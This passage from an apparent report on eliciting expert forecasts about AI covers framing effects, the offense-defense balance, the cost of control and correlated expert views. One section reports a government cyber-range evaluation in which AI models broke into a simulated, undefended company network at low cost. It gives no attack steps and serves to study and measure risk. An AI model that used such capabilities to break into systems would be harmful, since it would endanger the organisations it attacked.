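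One person could believe both forecasts if they expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, to a doubling every two and a half to three years. A few panelists may think that. More likely, people extend the recent trend when asked about the end of the year, and pick a distant date when asked about a milestone that sounds distant. Superforecasters were much closer to consistent, expecting 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028.

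### Which differences are framing effects?

| Pair of answers | Could one person hold both? | Kind of difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, or 30% | No | Framing effect |
| Extinction at 5%, or at 1 in 15 million | No | Framing effect |
| Extinction from AI at 5%, or from losing control of AI at 10% | No | Framing effect, perhaps enlarged by round numbers |
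| All tasks in 2047, or all occupations in 2116 | Only if a job is more than its tasks | Mostly a framing effect |
| 3.4-hour tasks in 2026, and eight-hour tasks in 2030 | Only if progress slows sharply | Probably a framing effect |
| 5% chance of extinction, and misinformation as the greatest worry | Yes | Different questions |
| 23% of votes for "rapid", and no chance of it winning | Yes | Different questions |
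| AGI vote in 2050, and all tasks in 2047 | Yes | Different questions, and different experts |

When different wordings of the same question produce different forecasts, averaging them is defensible, and the gap between them is a minimum estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. A planner who uses the all-tasks date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey should treat it as a range from 2040 to 2057, before accounting for disagreement among the researchers. When the questions themselves differ, an average is meaningless, and the planner has to decide which question the decision depends on. A government choosing how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs the probability of one, even if few researchers would name catastrophe as their greatest worry.

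## Asking about the offense-defense balance and the cost of control

Questions about the offense-defense balance and the cost of control have no agreed unit. An expert who says AI "favors offense" may mean that attacks will get cheaper, do more damage or happen more often. One who says control is "expensive" may be thinking of a safety team's salaries or of losing a race to China. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level are at least all given in years, though they can move by decades when the wording of the question changes.

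### A balance for each kind of attack

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used it to explain when the security dilemma is most dangerous. In this dilemma, a country's efforts to protect itself make its neighbors feel less safe. If attacking is easier than defending, countries feel more threatened and have more reason to strike first. Jervis described the ease of attack in terms of how much a country must spend on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on attack, and how much a country gains by moving first.

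Most later writers kept only the comparison of spending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. They were replying to critics who said the balance had no accepted definition and nobody could measure it.

If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio of their investments is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the ratio depends on how analysts measure investment and success. Analysts can measure investment in money, military capability or lost national welfare, and success as land taken, the value of that land or simply a win. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense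 balance, for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

Asking "Does AI favor offense?" assumes that one answer holds for every field, though the answer may differ between them. A software company can send a patch to millions of customers overnight. Biology has no equivalent, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI model that predicts proteins very well but still can't easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker model. A malware analyst and a virologist could give opposite answers, each correct for their own field, and a survey would record them as disagreeing about AI.

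Even specialists in one field use the term "offense-defense balance" differently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists meanings including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage, vulnerability to coercion and difficulty. These can move in different directions. If AI lets criminals run ten times as many small frauds while banks get better at stopping the big ones, attacks become more common but total damage may fall.

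The same paper argues that it probably isn't very useful to ask which side the balance favors, because the goal is to push it toward defense either way. That seems right for a charity deciding whether to fund defensive research, since the answer wouldn't change its decision. But a developer deciding whether to release a model that finds security holes still needs an answer, at least for the attacks the model would make easier.

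Even a clear answer doesn't always show which direction is better. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they then pay for big armies and still fight large wars. A large offensive advantage makes war likely but shorter and cheaper, so in this model a small shift toward defense can leave both states worse off. The result doesn't obviously carry over to cybercrime, where a target such as a hospital only defends itself and has no army to cut.

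### More investment can reverse the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main argument is that the balance can change direction as both sides invest more. One of their models concerns "zero days", security holes that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has $N$ holes, of which the attacker finds $A$ and the defender finds and closes $D$. If the two sides search independently, each hole the attacker finds has a chance of $(N-D)/N$ of being one the defender missed. The attacker can therefore expect to hold

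$$E[S] = A \cdot \frac{N-D}{N}$$

zero days. With ten holes and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Holes each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because two sides who each find a few holes will usually find different ones. Later it helps the defender, because there are few holes left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border is easy to walk around, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as useful.

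Two experts can therefore agree about everything AI will do and still give opposite answers, if one imagines tools that take both sides from one hole to five and the other imagines tools that take them from five to ten. Unless a survey specifies how good the tools are and who has them, its readers can't tell this difference from a real disagreement.

The model makes two strong assumptions: that the two searches are independent and that nobody adds new holes. Automated tools may tend to find the same holes, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the long run favors defense only if defenders can find most of the holes in their systems faster than new ones appear.

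The assumption most likely to fail is that both sides invest. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out, an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, regardless of what would happen if both invested heavily. Many organizations run custom software that they have to secure themselves. In the ten-hole example, if attackers go from finding two holes to finding eight and a hospital still finds two, the expected number of zero days attackers hold rises from 1.6 to 6.4. If the defender kept pace, it would stay at 1.6. The same AI tools could therefore leave a large technology company no worse off while putting the hospital in much more danger.

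### Naming the attacks makes them seem likelier

Listing specific attacks in a survey instead of asking the abstract question introduces a different problem, which psychologists have studied since at least the 1970s. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Unpacking" a description into its parts tends to raise the probability people assign. For example, people usually think "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is more likely than "death from an accident", though the two mean the same thing.

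Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. On average, doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities, now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%. The average probability for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

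In another experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack, and each judged the chance of just one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years, which add up to 164%. A further test with 149 medical students suggests that people don't simply overestimate whatever they are asked about. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and half the chance that he would die during it, and their averages added up to 99%. The excess appeared only when the alternative to the named outcome combined several outcomes that weren't listed.

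The effect also influenced decisions. When a case description named five possible causes of a headache and fever, 32% of students recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it named only sinusitis. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

Surveys about AI and security can easily describe attacks more vividly and specifically than defenses. They may name ransomware, engineered viruses and drone swarms, but group software repairs, fraud detection, vaccines and everything else under "better defenses." Support theory predicts that respondents will then assign too much probability to attacks.

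### How a menu tilts the answer

Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), attribute much of this kind of effect to the list itself. They think people start by giving every option an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. The answers then depend on how the organizers divided up the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence.

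Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe the experiments in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research Volume III* (2005). In one, members of a professional society for decision analysis forecast how many members it would have in five years. Everyone chose among five ranges, but half saw "more than 1,000" as a single range while the other half saw it split into four. Fox and Clemen ran similar tests on business students with two stock indexes, the familiar NASDAQ and the unfamiliar Jakarta index.

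| Event | Median when it was one option | Median when it was split up | Implied weight on equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% (1 of 5 options) | 27% (4 of 5) | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 0.5 |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 1 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published medians. It assumes that a person's answer is a mixture,

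$$\text{answer} = w\,\frac{k}{n} + (1-w)\,b,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ options belong to the event, $b$ is what the person would say without any influence from the list, and $w$ is the weight on equal shares. For the NASDAQ, the answers moved by 25 points when the equal share moved by 50, so $w$ is 0.5. For the Jakarta index it is 1, meaning that the median student's answer came entirely from the list. Knowledge helps, then, but even professional decision analysts didn't escape the effect.

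Now suppose a survey asks, "Which of these will AI strengthen most by 2030?" and offers cyberattacks, biological attacks, military attacks and defense. Take an expert who, without a list, would give attacks of all kinds 40% and defense 60%. These are the probabilities the expert would give to attacks in total:

| Menu | $w$ = 0.25 | $w$ = 0.5 | $w$ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three attacks, one defense | 48.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
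| One attack, one defense | 42.5% | 45% | 50% |
| One attack, three defenses | 36.3% | 32.5% | 25% |

With the middle weight, the first menu moves an expert from leaning toward defense to leaning toward offense. If most of a panel thought like this expert, the headline would be that experts expect AI to favor attackers. This could happen without any intent on the part of the organizers, who may just have found it easier to think of attacks.

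Support theory and partition dependence overlap, but they suggest different remedies. If unpacking is the problem, organizers should describe attack and defense in equal detail. If the number of options is the problem, detail within one option is harmless. Fox and Clemen have some evidence for the second view. People gave no higher probability to "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school other than Wharton" topping a ranking than to "a school other than Wharton", but the total was higher when each school had its own line. Most people would think of schools like Harvard without being prompted, though, so naming an attack that respondents had never considered might still raise their estimate, however the survey lays it out.

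Both effects may also be smaller than the early experiments suggest. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four related 2003 studies online with 603 Americans. They call the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker, and they found no consistent support for an effect on one of the judgment questions or in the study where people made choices.

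A menu with one attack and one defense pulls people toward 50%, so it isn't neutral. It is safer to give different menus to randomly chosen groups and publish all the answers. If the groups' answers barely differ, the experts have real opinions about the balance.

### Elicitations with measurable outcomes

Organizers can avoid much of this by asking about outcomes that somebody will count. For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That estimate fell to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

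This is close to what a policymaker wants to know about offense and defense in biology, because one number reflects both sides' efforts. But screening also stops people who never use AI, so it would lower the 0.3% as well. The right comparison is with that lower figure, so the forecasts don't show that the safeguards cancel almost all of the danger from AI. They also leave out the cost of the safeguards, so they can't give a ratio like Glaser and Kaufmann's.

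Researchers have done more of this work on cyberattacks, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) calls one of the most developed areas of AI risk modeling. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the expected yearly damage from a type of attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how these factors would change for one type of attack as AI scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. They used a modified Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and estimate again.

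The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. A probability can't exceed 100%, but the number of criminals whom AI might attract has no such limit. Because the model multiplies the factors, two experts who agree on the chance of success but differ threefold on each of the other three factors will differ 27-fold on the damage. The estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the experts disagreed most about the most capable AI.

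Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, which let them cover nine types of attack. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time raised the expected damage compared with little or no AI. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of the rise in quantities were often smaller, and they expressed more certainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and hope instead to help experts find where they disagree. The split into four factors suits that purpose well. Someone who thinks AI mainly brings in new criminals and someone who thinks it mainly makes existing ones more successful would both say "offense" but want different policies.

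### Cybercrime losses in 2031

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in May and June 2026 about money that victims report losing. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI for 2025, about double the $10.3 billion for 2022. The panel forecast future losses under the slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030:

| Median expert forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
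| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| After rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The 2031 figure is 52% higher in the rapid-progress scenario, in which experts saw a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. Those who forecast high losses argued that AI gives attackers the advantage, because old computer systems and human habits are slow to change.

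The forecasts are less alarming when compared with the recent trend. Cybercrime losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and would pass $80 billion in 2031 if that rate continued. The panel's figures imply growth to 2031 of about 14% a year if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is rapid. So the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than they have been growing, even if AI comes to match the best humans.

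The 2026 column looks odd too. The survey closed on 10 June, more than five months into the year. If losses up to then were running at the slow scenario's rate, losses in the rest of the year would have to be about 40% higher in the rapid scenario to reach $31 billion. Very advanced AI by 2030 does suggest that AI was already advancing fast in late 2026, but probably not fast enough to explain that difference. Some panelists may have felt that they should give different numbers for the two scenarios in every year.

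Dollars reported to the FBI are a clear unit, but they don't measure the offense-defense balance. A bank that spends $1 billion on security and prevents $1 billion in fraud lowers the total, which doesn't include the bank's spending. The total also rises when more victims report their losses or when prices go up. And many panelists expected the growth to come from deception, such as fake videos and personalized messages, so a company deciding whether to release a model that finds software vulnerabilities would learn little from the forecast.

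### A network that nobody is defending

Laboratory tests seem to avoid the problems of expert opinion. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had broken into its toughest simulated company network in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was well secured and had no deliberately planted way in, though a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. No human or AI defender was monitoring the network.

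This is a striking measurement of offense. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, it shows how much an attacker achieves with a very low investment while the defender's investment stays fixed. But real defenders notice strange activity, disconnect machines and change passwords, and they can use the same AI models to do it. The attacker spent $168, but nobody has measured how much a defender would have to spend to stop the attacks. If $100 of AI monitoring would have stopped most of them, the result is good news for any company that buys it, but if it would have taken $100,000 a day, small companies are in serious trouble.

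The Institute could add AI defenders with different budgets and record how much they need to spend to stop half of the attacks. Asking forecasters to predict that figure for the next generation of models would be much better than asking them whether AI favors offense.

### Money, delay and lost capability

The cost of control has the same difficulty, with at least three units in play.

| Cost | Unit | Who pays first | Who else may pay |
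| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Dollars, or a share of the budget | The developer | Customers, or taxpayers if the government does the testing |
| Delay | Weeks | The developer, if rivals don't wait | People who would have benefited from the system sooner |
| Lost capability | Tasks that the system refuses or does worse | Users | The developer, if users switch to a rival |

An expert might say that control adds 10% to the cost of an AI system. For a project that takes 50 weeks and $1 billion, this could mean an extra $100 million, five more weeks, or a system that fails at one in ten of the tasks it could otherwise do. A rich company in a close race would pay the $100 million to avoid the five-week delay, while a university would accept the delay to save the money.

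Developers can also trade time, money and features against one another. Three testing teams may finish in five weeks what takes one team twelve, and switching off a risky feature saves testing but annoys customers. An expert who gives only a number of weeks has assumed a budget and a list of features without stating them. The cost of "reliable control" also depends on how low the risk must be. Cutting the chance of a serious incident from 5% to 1% may be cheap, while cutting it to 0.01% may be impossible on any budget.

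There seems to be no formal expert elicitation of these costs comparable to the studies of biology and cyberattacks, although a little-known one may exist. In June 2026, the median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The forecast covers how likely a restriction is, but not what it would cost.

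Organizers could start with real cases. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. Both companies lost time and sales, and some OpenAI users also lost capability. Organizers could ask experts to estimate these losses and, if the companies later published them, check whose estimates were close.

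### The price of a slower pace

Without an expert elicitation, the public has to rely on what people with a stake in the outcome say. In the 2026 debate about pacing AI development, much of the disagreement about cost comes from people counting different things.

The July statement by company employees asked for US support in building tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Building such tools mostly takes research money and diplomatic effort. Using them to slow development is a separate decision that would require much bigger sacrifices. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The signatures are evidence that insiders think the option is worth having, but they don't show much about what insiders would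 give up to use it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. How much a 90-day wait slows progress depends on how long a generation of models takes. If it takes a year, the wait makes the cycle a quarter longer and cuts the pace by a fifth. If AI has shortened the cycle to 90 days, the wait cuts the pace by half. The proposal is meant to guard against rapid self-improvement, so the wait would slow progress most in the situation it was designed for. The financial cost might be much smaller, since the company could still sell the model while waiting to use it for research.

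The effect of waiting also depends on who else waits. A company that waits alone loses up to 90 days to its rivals. If every company waits, none falls behind, but people get the next model later. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". By that reasoning, American companies would fall behind Chinese rivals even if all of them waited.

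Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge fits the plan's mandatory risk assessments and evaluators inside the companies better than it fits the wait. If the assessments and evaluators cost each company $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion and 5% for one with $1 billion, which would favor the larger company. The wait wouldn't have this effect, because each company would serve it on reaching the threshold, so a rival 60 days behind would stay 60 days behind.

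Sacks's charge is about Amodei's motives, but Sacks also has a position to defend, as an adviser to an administration that has largely resisted binding AI rules. Each man's interest suggests which figures he is likely to leave out, though it doesn't show what the plan would cost. A company leader who wants rules for everyone has reason to quote the cost in days, which makes it look small, while an opponent has reason to quote it as ground lost to China.

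Companies' lobbying may be more informative. New York legislator Alex Bores wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. Lobbying budgets can be used to estimate roughly how much a company expects a rule to cost it. A company that spends $5 million to make a rule ten percentage points less likely presumably expects the rule to cost it at least $50 million. This estimate covers only the company's own costs, though, and a company may also fight a cheap rule because it fears an expensive one later.

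A formal elicitation could ask the same experts how much money and how many weeks of lead developers would lose by waiting 90 days in three cases: one company waits, all American companies wait, or every leading developer in the world waits. If the losses were high in the first two cases and low in the third, much of the quarrel between Amodei and Bessent would be about whether China would agree to wait and whether anyone could check. Those are questions for experts on China and on arms control, whom surveys of AI researchers don't reach.

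## How shared sources and networks make expert views correlated

Agreement among experts is good evidence that a claim is true when the experts reached their views separately. Suppose 25 experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If 24 of them copied the twenty-fifth, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, although the vote will be unanimous and look more convincing.

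The argument therefore works only if the experts' errors are independent, a premise that people rarely state. AI experts read the same papers, argue on the same forums and often work for the same few employers, so the premise is doubtful for them even in a survey with the right respondents and well-worded questions.

### Correlated views and correlated errors

Experts can agree for a good reason, as when weather forecasters all predict rain from the same accurate satellite pictures. An average of their views is less reliable when their errors are correlated, meaning that when one expert is wrong, the others tend to be wrong in the same direction, as forecasters would be if the satellite were faulty.

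Each expert's forecast of when AGI will arrive is the true date plus an error the whole group shares and an error of the expert's own. The spread of the forecasts reflects only the experts' own errors. If 50 experts name dates within five years of one another, they may share either an excellent method or a bad one. With weather forecasts, anyone can find out which by waiting a day, but nobody can do that yet for the arrival of AGI.

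### The effective number of experts

The effective number of experts is how many independent experts would give an average as reliable as that of a correlated group. Suppose there are $n$ experts, each expert's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two experts' errors is $r$. The variance of their average forecast is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances that average $r\sigma^2$, so

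$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

The average of $m$ independent experts has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it. Here are the results for five experts, for the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, and for the 2,778 respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey:

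| Experts asked | $r$ = 0.1 | $r$ = 0.3 | $r$ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If $r$ is 0.3, the survey's extra 2,753 people add about as much as a third of one independent expert. (A big sample still has other uses, such as showing how opinion varies within the field.)

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the upper bounds on how precise and valuable such information can be "tend to be remarkably low". This result was odd enough that a later article in the same journal, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), set out to explain it intuitively.

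The 0.3 is only an illustration, because there seems to be no published measurement of $r$ for AI forecasts. The conclusion depends heavily on the value of $r$. If $r$ were 0.01, the 2,778 respondents would count as 97 independent experts, which is enough for most purposes.

Ignoring $r$ makes a survey look far too precise. Suppose the respondents' dates for some milestone have a standard deviation of 20 years. The textbook formula, which assumes independence, gives the average a standard error of less than five months. If $r$ is 0.3, the true standard error is about 13 years.

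### Shared evidence in an average

Experts' errors can be correlated even if no expert copies another. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision maker should combine expert opinions that are dependent because the experts share information. In an invented example, each of 25 experts forecasts by averaging ten equally useful observations about AI progress. Three are famous results that all 25 know, and the other seven are known only to that expert. The correlation between two experts' errors is the shared fraction of their evidence, or 0.3.

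Together, the experts have 178 different observations (3 + 25 × 7). But the average of their forecasts is only as reliable as about 30 observations, because it counts the three famous results 25 times each. A forecast that weighted all 178 equally would be much more reliable. This gives organizers a reason to ask experts what they have seen as well as what they forecast.

### What happens when people see each other's estimates

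In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's answers affected the answers of 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in 12 groups of 12, and answered six questions five times each. The questions were about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. Students saw no one else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average after each round for another two, and every answer for the last two. Payment depended only on accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

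Seeing others' answers greatly narrowed the spread of the students' estimates and made the students more confident, but it didn't significantly reduce their collective error. It also left the truth closer to the edge of the group's range. Ideally, six of 12 estimates would fall on each side of the truth, but social information reduced the number on the smaller side by about one. A government that asked such a group for advice would see a narrow range of answers and could easily conclude that the truth was near the middle.

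The students themselves did better than this suggests. For squared errors, the following always holds:

$$\text{error of the average} = \text{average individual error} - \text{variance of the estimates}.$$

If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the typical individual must have become more accurate. Farrell later reanalyzed the same data and found this improvement. Copying helped the students who copied, but it made the spread of their answers more misleading to outsiders.

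Organizers can also use the equation to measure $r$, because the error of the average divided by the average individual error is about $1/m$. If they calculated this ratio over many AI questions whose answers are now known and got 0.3, their panel would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts on questions of that kind. It might be equivalent to fewer on AGI, where experts have less evidence of their own to weigh against what everyone has read.

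### The shape of the network

Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the Zurich groups were too small and too few to reveal an improvement in group accuracy. The dissertation includes a larger experiment, which Becker and colleagues published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to make estimates from pictures, such as how many candies were in a jar. Each person answered three times. Between rounds, 1,040 people in networks of 40 saw the average answer of their neighbors, while the other 320 revised their answers alone.

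In 13 of the networks everyone had the same number of neighbors. In the other 13, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else and so had much more influence. The spread of answers fell by more than 40% in both kinds of network, but accuracy changed in different ways:

| Network | Error of the group's mean | Error of the group's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal connections | down 10% | down 12% |
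| Central person pulls toward the truth | down 43% | down 48% |
| Central person pulls away from the truth | up 19% | up 32% |

People working alone barely improved, so the gains in the equal networks came from social influence. The centralized networks showed no reliable gain overall. Their groups followed the person in the middle, who might be right or wrong.

The equal networks improved because accurate people changed their answers less. Suppose the truth is 100, Ann says 96 and Bob says 60, for an average of 78. If Ann moves 10% of the way toward Bob's answer and Bob moves halfway toward hers, they reach 92.4 and 78, and the average rises to 85.2. If both move 30% of the way, the average stays at 78. If Ann moves halfway and Bob moves only 10%, it falls to 70.8. Influence therefore helps a group if the more accurate people are also more confident. They were in this experiment, even after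 Becker adjusted for accurate people's tendency to start closer to their neighbors.

Centralized influence isn't always worse, however. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Decentralized influence gave lower errors when the first estimates followed a roughly symmetrical bell curve, but centralized influence gave lower errors when a few estimates were enormous. A few enormous estimates can badly distort an average, and a central person chosen at random probably didn't give one of them.

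Forecasts of AI dates have this shape, which is why the mean wait for full automation in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was hundreds of thousands of years. Following one sensible forecaster would beat that mean, but so would taking the median, which doesn't require anyone to identify the sensible forecaster. The finding is therefore a weak argument for letting one forecaster lead the field.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, and the participants mostly exchanged bare numbers. AI experts exchange arguments too, which can correct errors or spread them. The benefit in the equal networks also depended on the confident participants being the accurate ones, and it is unclear whether this is true of AI experts.

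### Whom people defer to on timelines

At least one forecaster has been very influential in the AI safety community. Sam Clarke, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, invited readers to say whose views on timelines they relied on most. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered. The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were the respondent's own judgment and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions.

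Respondents could name up to three sources but didn't say how much weight each one got, so the survey can't give a value for $r$. A simple model shows how little weight it takes. If everyone gives 40% weight to the same forecaster and 60% to a judgment of their own, and the forecaster and the separate judgments are all equally reliable, the correlation between their errors is

$$r = \frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+0.6^2} \approx 0.31.$$

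People who mostly think for themselves can still provide only about as much information as three independent experts. At equal weights, $r$ is 0.5 and the limit is two.

Cotra's best-known forecast came from a 2020 model called Biological Anchors, which compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. It put the median date for AGI at around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that AI has since progressed faster than the model assumed, and that analyses with newer data give dates around 2030. They also note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model. Everyone who had borrowed the 2050 date would have needed the same correction. When Cotra revised her forecast to an earlier date, many of them probably did the same, and an observer could have mistaken this for dozens of independent revisions.

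The 91 volunteers may not be typical even of those two forums, and the survey is four years old. It probably understates deference, because people like to say that they think for themselves. One respondent later admitted that they had perhaps been too eager to claim an independent view, when they had picked up much of it by spending time with a group of people. Some of the less popular people on the list may themselves have been deferring to the popular ones.

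### Passing a borrowed view on

Borrowed views cause further trouble when people pass them on as their own. Suppose Ann puts some risk at 40%, while Bob and Carol each privately think 10%. Bob hears Ann's estimate, averages it with his own and tells people 25%. Carol then averages Ann's 40%, Bob's 25% and her own 10%, and gets 25%. Ann's opinion has half the weight in that average because Bob's answer already included it, though Carol thinks she has weighted all three people equally. If Bob had reported his private 10%, Carol would have reached 20%.

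Clarke advises saying whom you are deferring to and asking others how they reached their numbers. A contributor to *Broad timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and usually states probabilities close to their own non-deferring view to avoid "deference cascades". After taking others' opinions into account, this person has a somewhat later median and a wider range. They admit that the two views are difficult to separate, since their own view comes from talking to many people. Survey organizers could ask for both numbers, although respondents would be guessing at the non-deferring one.

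### A field with its own channels

Most fields have shared textbooks and famous names, but AI safety is unusual in how much of its teaching happens outside universities. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe four channels that develop and spread the field's ideas: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. People therefore learn the field's views partly from forecasts. A newcomer who reads a well-known forecast while deciding on a career may repeat it years later when answering a survey about timelines.

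The community's members work across the technology industry, academia and policy organizations, according to a Princeton CITP abstract for a talk by Ahmed. A panel of a company engineer, a professor and a government adviser may therefore look diverse even if all three learned about AI risk from the same websites. Asking panelists which forums they read and who trained them would reveal more about $r$ than their job titles do.

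For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean asked AI safety experts what big mistakes their community had made, and their answers included insularity. McLean also asked them to answer from their own model of the world rather than defer to others. That request can remove some conscious deference, but not the effect of years of shared reading. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

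The correlation between experts' views doesn't measure how often the field is wrong. People who study the same problem will share sources, and those sources may be correct. Critics of AI safety also have their own conferences, heroes and favorite papers, so a count of skeptical machine learning researchers likewise overstates the number of independent opinions.

### What each further voice added in September 2026

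Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought several public warnings, which seemed to reinforce one another. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and that an insider is three times as likely to give a warning if it is serious as if it isn't. One warning raises the reader's estimate to 25%. A second independent warning raises it to 50%, a third to 75% and a fourth to 90%. If the last three people are only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 25%.

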